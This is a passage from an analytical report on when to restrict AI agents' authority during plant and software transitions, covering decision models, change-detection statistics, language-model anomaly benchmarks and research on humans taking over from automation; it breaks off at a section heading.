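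This is the same kind of comparison as a > h + d + c, with *d* rising steeply as the runway runs out. Inagaki also considers whether a better display could justify leaving the decision with the pilot. The message "engine failure" means abort before V1 and go after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. A display could show "abort" or "go" instead. In experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

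Another difficulty is that people may have little attention to spare. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's observation that people have the least capacity to deal with an aid when they most need it. If Rouse is right, *c* will be highest in the transitions where people would have to take over under the proposal.

In a simpler model, from *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012), a car's computer detects that the car ahead is braking hard and that the driver has not reacted. It can sound a warning or apply the brakes. If it recognises 93% of these emergencies and drivers respond in time to 70% of warnings (invented figures), automatic braking prevents 93% of the accidents and warnings prevent 65%. False alarms are equally frequent either way, but they do more harm with automatic braking, because the car behind may hit one that stops for no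 reason. For dangerous lane changes, Inagaki and Sheridan also consider "soft protection", in which the computer stiffens the steering wheel but the driver can still turn it. This lets the computer act immediately while reducing the harm from a wrong intervention.

Nuclear plant design follows a similar idea. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically in fast-developing faults and that the plant's safety should not depend on operators' actions for about 30 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency likewise advises analysts of design-basis accidents not to rely on operators' actions until a conservative time has passed. It suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

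"Credit" here means that the safety analysis may rely on the action. In the British version, the waiting period starts when the plant alerts the operators. If an alarm sounds one minute after a fault and the operators could be ready by minute 12, the analysis still cannot rely on them before minute 31, or before minute 41 if they would need 40 minutes to diagnose the problem. The operators may act earlier, either to start a safety system themselves or to intervene if one fails, but the design should prevent them from overriding one that is working correctly.

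ONR explains the 30 minutes as a design principle, based on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. In the model, *h* starts high and falls with time. The period does not come from measurements of how long people need, and ONR accepts shorter times where the task is simple. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm only has to stop the crane, which is always the right response and makes the load safe.

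Both arguments show that requiring a person's approval in every transition would be a mistake, but they concern machines very different from a general-purpose AI agent. The take-off computer would choose between two actions, using a few measurements and a rule fixed beforehand. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) describes a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki argues that such life-saving actions are acceptable if the operator has approved them beforehand. An agent that can run any command has no comparable list of actions for an operator to approve.

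Nuclear analysts also demand a lot of evidence before they rely on a machine. Under the IAEA guidance, they may count on safety systems that meet rules for quality assurance, periodic testing and equipment qualification, but they must still assume conservative performance and a further failure in one component. They may not count on ordinary control systems to help, yet they must include any that would make the accident worse. An AI agent running a plant would presumably be treated as an ordinary control system, so the analysis would include the harm it might do but not the benefit.

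The nuclear rule is therefore less of an objection than it first appears. Automatic protection brings the reactor to a state where it can safely be left for a while, partly by removing the heat that the fuel still produces after shutdown. This keeps *d* low enough for people to take half an hour to act. An operator of AI agents could similarly have a narrow, tested function take the system to a holding point, where the general-purpose agent waits for a person.

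A narrow function can still be unsafe, though, if no one has verified it in the operating conditions where it will act. AWS's health checks were narrow automatic functions, and they removed healthy capacity during the October 2025 recovery. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot accidentally selected the autopilot's go-around mode and then tried to land. Inagaki recounts that the autopilot treated the pilot's efforts as a disturbance and countered them more and more strongly until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

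The reply also does not refute Inagaki's mathematics, which depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much loss its errors cause, regardless of how it works internally. If tests showed that a general-purpose agent had a low enough *a* in some transition, the same reasoning would favour leaving it in charge. The main reason to restrict such agents is that nobody has shown this yet.

### Which quantities are unknown

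Engineers can often estimate *d*. Nuclear safety cases must state the latest time a safety action can start and still succeed, and a software company can work out what each minute of an outage costs. The cost of attention is also measurable, though companies may not publish it. At a hearing about the blackout, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA. Experiments on people taking over from automation provide some evidence about *h*, but few involve a job that an AI agent has left half-finished. The model also assumes that the agent has correctly identified which regime it is in, and a mistake about this changes every term.

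The largest gap is *a*. If an agent completes *n* transitions without a serious failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such transitions. A single plant unit that started up as often as the one at Texas City would need almost 800 years to complete that many. A company with 100 clusters like Google's, each going through about 42 upgrades and capacity changes a year, would need less than nine months. Plants will have to rely on simulators, which are likely to be least accurate in unusual transitions. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because a new version of the underlying model may make different mistakes.

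Inagaki mentions an older form of this complaint from Thomas Sheridan, who wrote in 2002 that comparing the abilities of people and machines requires data specific to the context, and that these data are mostly unavailable.

An operator who is uncertain about *a* still has to decide, and a small chance that *a* is very high can outweigh a large chance that it is low. In the first worked case, restriction gives an expected loss of 3.5. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90% chance that *a* is only 1 and a 10% chance that it is 40, because the agent may have a serious flaw that appears only in this transition. The average is 4.9, so restricting the agent is better even though it is probably unnecessary. If tests then ruled out the flaw, *a* would be 1, and continuing the restriction would raise the expected loss by 2.5 per decision.

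## How quickly a change of regime can be detected

To restrict an agent during transitions, an operator has to know when one begins. Often this is already recorded. A planned shutdown has a schedule, maintenance work has a permit, a software release has a deployment record, and a plant's control system may hold the current state of each unit. These announced transitions need no detection. Crashes, surges in load and slow failures usually come unannounced, so an operator has to infer them from readings, which takes time and produces false alarms.

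### Announced transitions

Some control systems publish their state in a form that other programs can read. The OPC Foundation sets standards for exchanging industrial data, and its *Annex F System State (Informative)* gives a sample model with six states: Operating, StartingUp, ShuttingDown, Shutdown, OutOfService and Maintenance. A state applies to everything below the labelled object in the plant's hierarchy, and a site can run several of these models at once. One reboiler could therefore be out of service while its column operates, which is the distinction that mattered at Geismar. In an example from the OPC Foundation's *F.1 Overview*, taking a tank out of service switches off its level alarms until it returns to service. An agent's permissions could depend on these state labels too.

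The International Society of Automation (ISA) describes alarm settings that change with planned states, such as start-up, and after unplanned events, such as a compressor trip. An unplanned transition can therefore still be announced, because the compressor's controls normally signal the trip at once. *ISA-106* (Robinson, 2023) introduces a standard for automating start-ups, shutdowns, hold steps and changes of feed or product. A program running such a procedure tracks which step it has reached, which is more useful to an agent than a single label for the whole start-up.

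Labels can be wrong, as "standby" was at Geismar. A permit may stay open after the work has finished, and an engineer may change something without recording it. A few simple checks would catch some of these errors. For example, a unit marked Shutdown should have no feed flowing into it. Transitions that an agent causes are the easiest to label, because its software can change the label before sending the restart command.

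### The CUSUM rule

The statistical theory of quickest change detection deals with unannounced transitions. A detector receives readings one at a time and should raise an alarm soon after their pattern changes, but rarely before. The simplest method, which Walter Shewhart introduced for factories around 1930, raises an alarm when a single reading crosses a limit, and ignores all earlier readings. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a rule that adds up the evidence across readings, now known as CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum").

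CUSUM uses the likelihood ratio, which is how probable a reading is under the new regime divided by how probable it is under the old one. The detector keeps a score S and updates it with each reading:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log of the likelihood ratio)

The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*. The score keeps falling back to zero in the old regime, where the logarithms are negative on average, and climbs in the new regime, where they are positive on average.

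Suppose temperature readings follow a bell curve around their normal value, and a transition raises their average by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely readings scatter. The logarithm is then x − 0.5, where x is the reading's distance above normal in standard deviations. A reading of 1.8 adds 1.3 to the score, and if the next reading is 0.2, it subtracts 0.3. After the change, the score rises by an average of 0.5 per reading.

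*Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that no rule can have the shortest delay for every moment of change. In 1971 Gary Lorden therefore judged each rule by its worst-case average delay, where the change comes at the worst time and follows the least helpful readings. He proved that CUSUM is nearly the best rule by this measure when false alarms are very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly the best rule by this measure at any false alarm rate.

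Lorden's result also gives a formula for the delay. If false alarms must be at least γ readings apart on average, a threshold of h = log γ is high enough, and the delay is about log γ / *I*. Here *I* is the average gain in the score per reading after the change. For a shift of δ standard deviations, *I* = δ²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay.

Allowing one false alarm per 10,000 one-minute readings, or about one a week, gives h = 9.2. The last column of the table below shows how long a limit on single readings would take to detect a change at the same false-alarm rate.

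| Shift, in standard deviations | Gain per reading (*I*) | Delay with CUSUM | Delay with a limit on single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 minutes | 5 hours |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 4.9 hours | 64 hours |

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) plots a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in the graph. A related detector took about 500 readings to find it, which would be more than eight hours at one reading a minute.

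The formula gives a somewhat longer delay than necessary, because a threshold of log γ produces fewer false alarms than the limit allows. With a standard correction, the estimated gap between false alarms is about 64,000 readings for a shift of one standard deviation. Lowering the threshold to 7.4 would bring the rate back to one in 10,000 readings and cut the delay to 15 minutes. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the same adjustment cuts the delay from nearly five hours to about two and a half.

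Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of one standard deviation with a detector that also uses the prior probability of a change. Reducing the chance of a false alarm from 5.6 in 1,000 to 5.6 in 10,000 lengthened the average delay from 13.9 readings to 18.6. This helps an operator who monitors many variables. A hundred independent detectors, each with one false alarm a week, would together produce one every 100 minutes. Raising every threshold to 13.8 brings the total back to one a week, and a shift of one standard deviation then takes 28 minutes to detect instead of 18.

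Detection in 18 minutes would have been too slow at Geismar, where only three minutes were available. To raise an alarm in that time, CUSUM would have needed a shift of about two and a half standard deviations and one-minute readings from the reboiler, which had no instrument to supply them. At Texas City, 18 minutes would have been fast enough, but the level readings were false.

### Unknown regimes, correlated readings and slow drift

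CUSUM's guarantee holds only if the engineer knows how readings behave before and after the change, the readings are independent of each other, and the change is sudden. Real transitions often meet none of these conditions.

An engineer usually has plenty of data from the steady state but little about a failure that has never happened. A wrong guess about the size of the shift can greatly delay detection. If a detector is designed for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is a quarter of that, its score still falls on average after the change. The alarm then depends on a chance run of high readings and takes about 23 hours, compared with about five for a detector designed for the smaller shift. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a remedy by the statistician Tze Leung Lai, which averages the likelihood ratio over many possible new regimes. To limit computation, it checks only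 for changes within a recent window. That window has to be at least about as long as the expected delay, so a short one will miss small shifts.

Correlation mainly causes false alarms. A vessel's temperature is usually close to what it was a minute ago, so one high reading tends to be followed by several more, and CUSUM treats each as independent evidence. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings, false alarms would be a few hours apart instead of weeks, by a rough calculation. The solution is to predict each reading from the previous ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. Lai proved that this form of CUSUM remains nearly optimal under fairly general conditions. Detection is still slower, because correlated readings contain less information. At a correlation of 0.5, the delay for a shift of one standard deviation triples to about 55 minutes.

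A slow drift is even harder to detect. If a variable rises steadily by one standard deviation over a day, a detector designed for a sudden shift of that size counts the first twelve hours as evidence for the old regime. Many monitoring systems also recalculate their baseline from recent data, so the drift may become part of the baseline and never trigger an alarm.

### Why half the alarms can be wrong

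Even a detector with good error rates can raise mostly false alarms if transitions are rare. Suppose a system is in transition 5% of the time, and a detector that checks it every minute flags 90% of transition minutes and 5% of steady ones. In 1,000 minutes, it would flag about 45 of the 50 transition minutes and about 48 of the 950 steady ones, so slightly more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

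Catching every transition minute would raise the figure only to 51%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 90%.

Announcing transitions makes the whole system safer but makes this problem worse for the detector. If schedules and labels cover four-fifths of the transition time, the unannounced transitions left to detect make up only 1% of all minutes. With the original error rates, in every 1,000 minutes the detector correctly flags 9 transition minutes and wrongly flags the same 47 or 48 steady ones, so only 16% of its flags are right. An operator should therefore set a stricter threshold once the announced transitions have been removed.

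Each false alarm also restricts the agent for no benefit, at the cost in delay and attention set out in the expected-loss calculation.

### When the agent's own actions move the readings

An agent's actions change the data that its detector monitors. If the agent lowers the heat on a column, the temperatures fall, and a detector that doesn't take the command as an input may report a new regime. Restricting the agent then stops its usual adjustments, which changes the data again and could be enough to keep the alarm on.

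The opposite error, missing a change that is under way, is more dangerous. A controller that keeps a temperature constant can mask a developing fault by opening a valve further and further. The temperature stays steady until the valve can open no further. A detector should therefore monitor the controller's outputs as well as the variables it controls.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a more general way to monitor streams of interactions with language models, which is to test for changes in how each observation depends on the past as well as in the observations themselves. If the past includes the agent's commands, the detector can test whether temperatures fell by more than the cut in heat explains. The paper adds that after an alarm, guarantees based on old calibration data may need to be suspended and rebuilt for the new regime. These guarantees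 include the detector's own false-alarm rate.

A detector that accounts for the agent's commands will not raise an alarm when the agent causes a transition, for example with a restart, because the commands fully explain the change. Those transitions have to be flagged from the agent's record of commands.

### How long since the last change, and which regime now

CUSUM gives a score and an alarm, but a probability makes it easier to decide whether to restrict an agent. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) estimates the "run length", the time since the last change. With each reading, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates each one according to how well that run length predicted the latest reading. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) states the assumptions, including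 that data from before a change don't help predict what comes after it.

Suppose the odds of a change are 1 to 1,000, and each new reading is 100 times as probable under a new regime as under the old one. One such reading raises the probability of a change to about 9%, and a second raises it to 91%. If the odds had started at 1 to 10 because of a maintenance schedule, one reading would have raised the probability to 91%. Raising the starting odds is also a good way to use announcements that are vague about timing, such as a contractor's promise to start some time in the afternoon.

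A long run length shows only that nothing has changed recently. If an agent regained full authority whenever the run length was long enough, it would also regain it on a column paused at total reflux.

Identifying the regime is a separate problem, which engineers often study on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables that makes two liquid products, G and H. In *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the plant makes equal masses of G and H in mode 1, a 90 to 10 ratio in mode 3, and a 10 to 90 ratio in mode 5. The paper tries to measure a "blind spot" in monitoring plants with several products. A likely reason for it is that a monitor trained on every mode at once treats a very broad range of readings as normal.

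*Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) points out that the data's statistics differ between modes, so a program trained on five modes may fail on a sixth. The simulator can also produce faults within a mode. *SensorSCAN* (2022) lists sudden steps, extra variability, slow drift in the reactions, and sticking valves. *An Evidential Real-Time Multi-Mode Fault Diagnosis Approach Based on Broad Learning System* (2023) tests six faults in each of four modes. A detector has to distinguish a fault from a deliberate change of product, since both change the readings.

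Tartakovsky and colleagues describe a rule by Lai that identifies a new regime only once the evidence for it exceeds the evidence for the steady state and for every other candidate by a set margin. It therefore takes longer to tell two similar regimes apart than to detect either one.

These benchmarks have limited relevance to transitions. The modes are all ways of producing G and H, so a program could identify every mode perfectly and still have no label for a start-up. The simulator's readings are also three minutes apart, so a delay of 18 readings lasts about 55 minutes.

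### Language models as detectors

An AI agent could instead judge from the charts and logs whether something has changed. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 750 multiple-choice questions about 63 real incidents at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Asked whether a chart showed an anomaly, GPT-5 was right 82.0% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have scored 84.7%, because nearly all the charts came from incidents. Two Datadog experts scored 89.3% on a sample of the questions.

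Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed anomalies from false alarms, but combining it with the F1 scores that Xie and colleagues also report gives the number of each. GPT-5 flagged 83 of the 94 anomalous charts and 9 of the 17 normal ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best accuracy of the general-purpose models, at 88.3%, and flagged all 94 anomalous charts but also 13 of the 17 normal ones. When GPT-5 received only a description and no chart, it flagged 15 of the 17 normal cases, so seeing the chart did help it avoid false alarms.

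A model with a false-alarm rate of 9 in 17, or 53%, would be useless for continuous monitoring. But the sample is tiny, and engineers had shared these charts while investigating incidents, so the normal ones may look more suspicious than charts from an ordinary quiet hour. Newer models have since replaced all those tested and may do better.

Models also had trouble identifying when an anomaly began. GPT-5.4 chose the right start time in 63.6% of cases and GPT-5 in 44.6%, compared with 67.9% for the experts. In one example, GPT-5 described a line as flat and normal because it missed gaps where a failed system had sent no data. The benchmark doesn't measure detection delay, since the models received the whole chart at once.

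A model's confidence in its own decisions is another possible signal, but it can miss some changes. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story. When only the mix of topics changed, each story still looked familiar, and detectors based on the models' confidence or internal representations missed the change. A simple statistical test on the models' last 50 answers caught 95–99% of these shifts. Monitoring an operations agent's confidence could miss a similar change, in which every alert looks ordinary but one kind has become ten times as common.

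Several recent systems leave detection to conventional programs. In *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026), ten algorithms vote on whether a change has happened and a language model explains it. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) compares an industrial system with a simulated copy and uses a language model mainly to confirm alarms. This method detected each of four simulated attacks within about one time window. It raised no false alarms in a run of about 1,400 steps, while a conventional baseline raised 273. However, a run of that length could plausibly have no false alarms even if the true rate were one in 500 steps, which is twenty times the rate in the CUSUM example.

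A language model can also write the detector. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly edit a short program for an hour, testing each version on artificial anomalies. The resulting programs compare the rhythms in a stretch of data with those in normal data, so they can detect a sensor stuck at an ordinary value. They ranked first more often than any rival on TSB-AD, a standard benchmark, and run without a graphics processor or a language model. On single-variable data in a second benchmark, the decades-old KMeans method had better precision. Neither benchmark measures how soon an alarm comes after a change of regime.

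An operator can also combine the dedicated detector with the agent's judgement. The table uses the detector from the base-rate example and GPT-5's error rates from *ARFBench*. It assumes that the system is in transition 5% of the time and that the detector and GPT-5 make mistakes independently.

| What triggers an alarm | Transition minutes caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated detector | 90% | 49% |
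| Language model | 88% | 8% |
| Either one | 99% | 9% |
| Both together | 79% | 61% |

If either the dedicated detector or the language model could restrict the agent, it would be restricted more than half the time. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but misses about a fifth of the transition time. On present evidence, the dedicated detector should raise the alarm, mainly because an engineer can set its false-alarm rate in advance and check it against months of recorded data. The engineer would have to remeasure a language model's rate after every update.

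The model may be more useful for explaining an alarm, although diagnosis is also difficult. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that the best model it tried scored 47% on diagnosing faults in cloud software. A model may also fail to give a usable answer. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested three models that anyone can download on reading security logs. They answered within five seconds on average, but one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, gave a usable answer in only 22 of 75 cases. An operator therefore has to decide beforehand whether an unusable answer counts as an alarm.

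Language models have one clear advantage in that they can read announcements nobody has put into a database. If an engineer writes in a chat channel that the storage servers will restart at noon, sensors will not detect the restart until noon. An agent that reads the message could raise a Bayesian detector's prior probability of a change, and the sensor readings would then show whether the change had happened.

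## Experiments on people taking over from automation

An agent that gives up authority usually gives it to a person, so the value of restricting an agent's autonomy depends on how well people take over. Researchers have studied these takeovers for more than forty years, mostly with drivers, pilots and students in simulators. The automation in these studies did one fixed job, unlike a general-purpose AI agent, but the person similarly had to take over a system that a machine had been running.

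### Better routine work, worse recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments in which people did the same task with different degrees of automation. The stages of the work are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more of a given stage or also takes on later stages. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, and compared the two rankings. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

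| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tends to help while it works and to make recovery worse when it stops. Tau measures how consistent this pattern is, not how much worse people perform. The failures were also complete breakdowns, whereas an agent that announces it is stepping back gives the person more warning.

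The effect on recovery was much stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose the action. This may be because people who choose actions themselves keep track of the system. But only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured recovery, so the figure is weak evidence.

If this finding holds up, it weakens the case for the popular restriction of making an agent ask for approval before it acts. The agent would still choose the action and the person would only accept or reject it, so people would still recover badly when they had to take over. Limiting the agent to reporting and diagnosis would help them recover better, but would also give them more work.

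Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict performance there at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so trends from simple tasks may not apply to complex work. Their objection has some force, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but it included so few studies of experts that it could easily have missed an effect.

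### The hardest tasks with the least practice

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what a system is doing, what that means and what will probably happen next. People can lose it simply because they no longer need it. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers using automation had worse situation awareness than manual drivers if they were also doing something else. Drivers are more likely to do something else in a highly automated car, because they no longer have to watch the road.

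The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when the automation can't cope. Operators no longer do the easy work, so they lose the practice that made them able to do the difficult work.

Bainbridge argues that operators lose manual skill when they only monitor a process. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. After months of watching a screen, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one, which makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from the operator's own clumsy adjustment. Operators also lose knowledge of how the plant behaves if they don't use it, and classroom teaching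 doesn't replace it.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information. At Texas City, the day shift had a one-line logbook entry about a column that was already overfull.

Watching the automation more closely doesn't help much because, according to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them write down the readings doesn't help either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

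How the argument applies to regime-awareness depends on which start-ups the agent hands over. If it runs most start-ups and hands over only those that look wrong, operators get the most difficult ones and almost no practice on normal ones. If it hands over every start-up, operators keep all the available practice, though at Texas City that was only about four start-ups a year for the whole unit. They would still arrive without a feel for the process, because the agent had been running it until then. Bainbridge already mentions plants with this second arrangement, where normal running and shutdown are automatic and start-up is manual.

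### How quickly drivers take over

Automated driving has produced far more data on handovers than any other field. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time ran from when the car signalled the driver to take over, or a hazard appeared, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72.

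Comparisons within the same study give the best evidence of what causes the difference:

| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
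| A sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

(The results for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies.)

Drivers take over from automation more slowly when they have more time, so a slow response is not necessarily a bad one. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took over after about 20 seconds on average. They may use the time to check the mirrors and adjust their seat. Some studies found fast but hazardous responses, with violent braking or steering, when drivers had little time.

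Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 129 studies measured only how long drivers took to take over, not how well they drove afterwards. A newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), credits it with finding that longer warnings also improve take-over performance. That conclusion comes from an earlier review of eleven studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite. It is plausible, but it has much less data behind it than a finding from all 129 studies would have.

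The times are probably too short as well. Studies usually left out drivers who never responded, and only five of the 129 used a real car. Accidents also depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one. The mean take-over time gives some indication of how slow those drivers are, because times varied much more in conditions with a longer mean (a correlation of 0.82).

Driving is also a poor model for a plant or a database because a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, whereas somebody has to query both stores to see a half-finished migration. The 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves is at least 300 times the average driver's take-over time. When an AI agent hands over control, the time a person needs to understand the situation probably matters much more than the time they need to reach the controls.

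### Passing control back and forth

Regime-awareness is a form of adaptive automation, in which control passes between a person and a machine as conditions change. Experiments on adaptive automation differ in when control passes and in which direction.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants also had to notice when that system failed, which they rarely did during the first 40 minutes. Everyone in one group then took over the engine task for ten minutes, while in another group only those who had monitored poorly did. After the system resumed the task, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

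This supports giving people control from time to time, but not specifically in hard periods. The ten minutes came at a planned point in the middle of the session and were meant to prepare people for later. A plant could do the same by having an operator run the unit by hand for part of an ordinary shift, well before a shutdown.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied how much the automation did and how much of the time it was on (20%, 40% or 60%). *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis that seems to describe the same experiment, had 30 participants. Low-level automation gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels gave better situation awareness, but this did not improve performance or reduce workload. Longer periods of automation made the work feel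 easier and left people more attention for a second task, watching a gauge. No single combination of level and time was best on every measure.

In these designs, control passed on a schedule. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) instead tied the switch to how busy people were. Forty students cleared simulated aircraft for landing while watching a gauge. When a student's gauge monitoring fell well below its level in training, an experimenter secretly turned on automation for the aircraft task. When monitoring recovered, the student got full control back. The automation therefore reduced people's work in hard periods, whereas regime-awareness would increase it.

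The benefit depended on what the automation did. Students did best when they chose which aircraft to clear and the automation completed the clearance. By the second trial, this group also did better during its manual minutes than students who had worked by hand throughout. Automation that analysed information helped less. It displayed a table of aircraft, speeds and possible collisions, and students monitored the gauge less well when they had the table, probably because they spent time studying the table. An agent that hands over with a long written explanation could distract people in the same way.

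An experiment with professional air traffic controllers produced similar evidence. Kaber and colleagues summarise this 1997 study, in which a computer advised controllers on arriving aircraft all the time, never, or only in heavy traffic. Mental workload increased least when the advice came only in heavy traffic. But Hilburn, who led this research, reports that in heavy traffic the controllers' pupils, which widen with mental effort, were about as wide with constant automation as with none. The controllers may already have been working as hard as they could.

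The newest pooled estimate, from Johnson (2025) in *Teaming With Technology*, is more favourable to adaptive automation in general. It combines 35 studies to compare adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. On average, adaptive automation improved performance by 0.35 standard deviations, failure handling by 0.30 and workload by 0.50. An effect of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would outperform a randomly chosen person without it about 60% of the time. Gains were largest when systems switched in response to a person's state and smallest when they switched in response to poor performance. Some people disliked having a machine take over as soon as they made a mistake.

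These averages should be treated as rough. All three 95% intervals have exactly the same width, which is unlikely for calculations from different data. Johnson also writes that intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, but according to their abstract, the intermediate levels did not. More importantly for regime-awareness, Johnson does not compare results by the direction of the switch. A system that takes work away from an overloaded pilot and one that gives that pilot more work would both count as adaptive.

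Reasonable evidence supports taking work away from people in hard periods and giving them some control in quiet ones. None of the adaptive experiments described here tested the proposal itself, which is to give people more control because a hard period is beginning. The closest evidence comes from driving, where the results depend heavily on how much warning people get. Experiments with 120 people on a simulated multitasking job also found that workload stays higher for a while after control passes between the person and the automation, in either direction.

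### How busy the receiving person already is

An agent's request might reach operators who are already busy or short of time, as event reports from nuclear plants illustrate. Researchers from the European Commission and from French and German safety institutes reviewed about 650 reported events connected with reactor shutdowns and described the results in Nuclear Engineering International. The reports cite excessive workload in the main control room, or schedule pressure, most often for start-up and the preparations for it. The researchers did not calculate rates because the databases have no common reporting rules. The reports also can't show how often operators manage a busy start-up without trouble.

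Shutdown and restart also make the work harder. Many alarms are already on, some instruments are disconnected or misleading, and the emergency procedures may not match the plant's current configuration. Contractors who know the plant less well than its staff work on several systems at once. One report blamed a "noisy and crowded" control room.

One of the researchers' recommendations applies almost directly to AI agents. Some plants issue work orders in advance and require contractors to phone the control room for permission before starting. The researchers advise against this because operators then face constant requests from different contractors. They recommend issuing an order only once all the conditions for the work are met. An agent that asked permission for each step of a start-up would add to those requests. Under the recommended approach, a program would check the conditions first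 and then send the operator a single request that was ready to approve.

The reports also describe misunderstandings between shifts. Staff sometimes call a test "completed" when the main part is finished but nobody has checked that the valves are back in position. If an agent uses the same word when it hands over, the next person may believe that the system is ready to run. The agent's handover message should list the checks that nobody has done yet.

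### What an approval rate can show

A restricted agent will often keep the work and ask a person to approve its actions. Approving actions is a smaller job than taking over, but Bainbridge points out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check them properly in real time. The person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. She also cites a 1980 experiment in which computer advice made results worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's answer.

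The experiments above give no error rate for people approving an AI agent's proposals. Companies could easily count how often their staff approve proposals, but that rate doesn't measure how often they approve harmful ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which are harmful, and people approve 97%. The 30 rejections could include all 20 harmful proposals or none of them.

The approval rate does set an upper limit on how many errors people catch. They can't reject more harmful proposals than they reject in total, so:

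largest possible share of harmful proposals caught = (1 − approval rate) / share of proposals that are harmful

If 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful and people approve 99% of proposals, they might be catching every error. If a transition raises the harmful share to 10% and people still approve 99%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. A company should worry if approval rates don't fall during transitions it believes are dangerous. Either the agent is as reliable as usual and the restriction may be unnecessary, or people are missing most of its mistakes.

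To measure directly how many errors operators miss, a company has to know which of the agent's proposals were wrong. It could insert known mistakes, preferably in a simulator. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Some loss of trust may be appropriate for an agent that nobody has shown to be reliable, but operators who distrust it too much will repeat all its work.

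### Handing over before the transition starts

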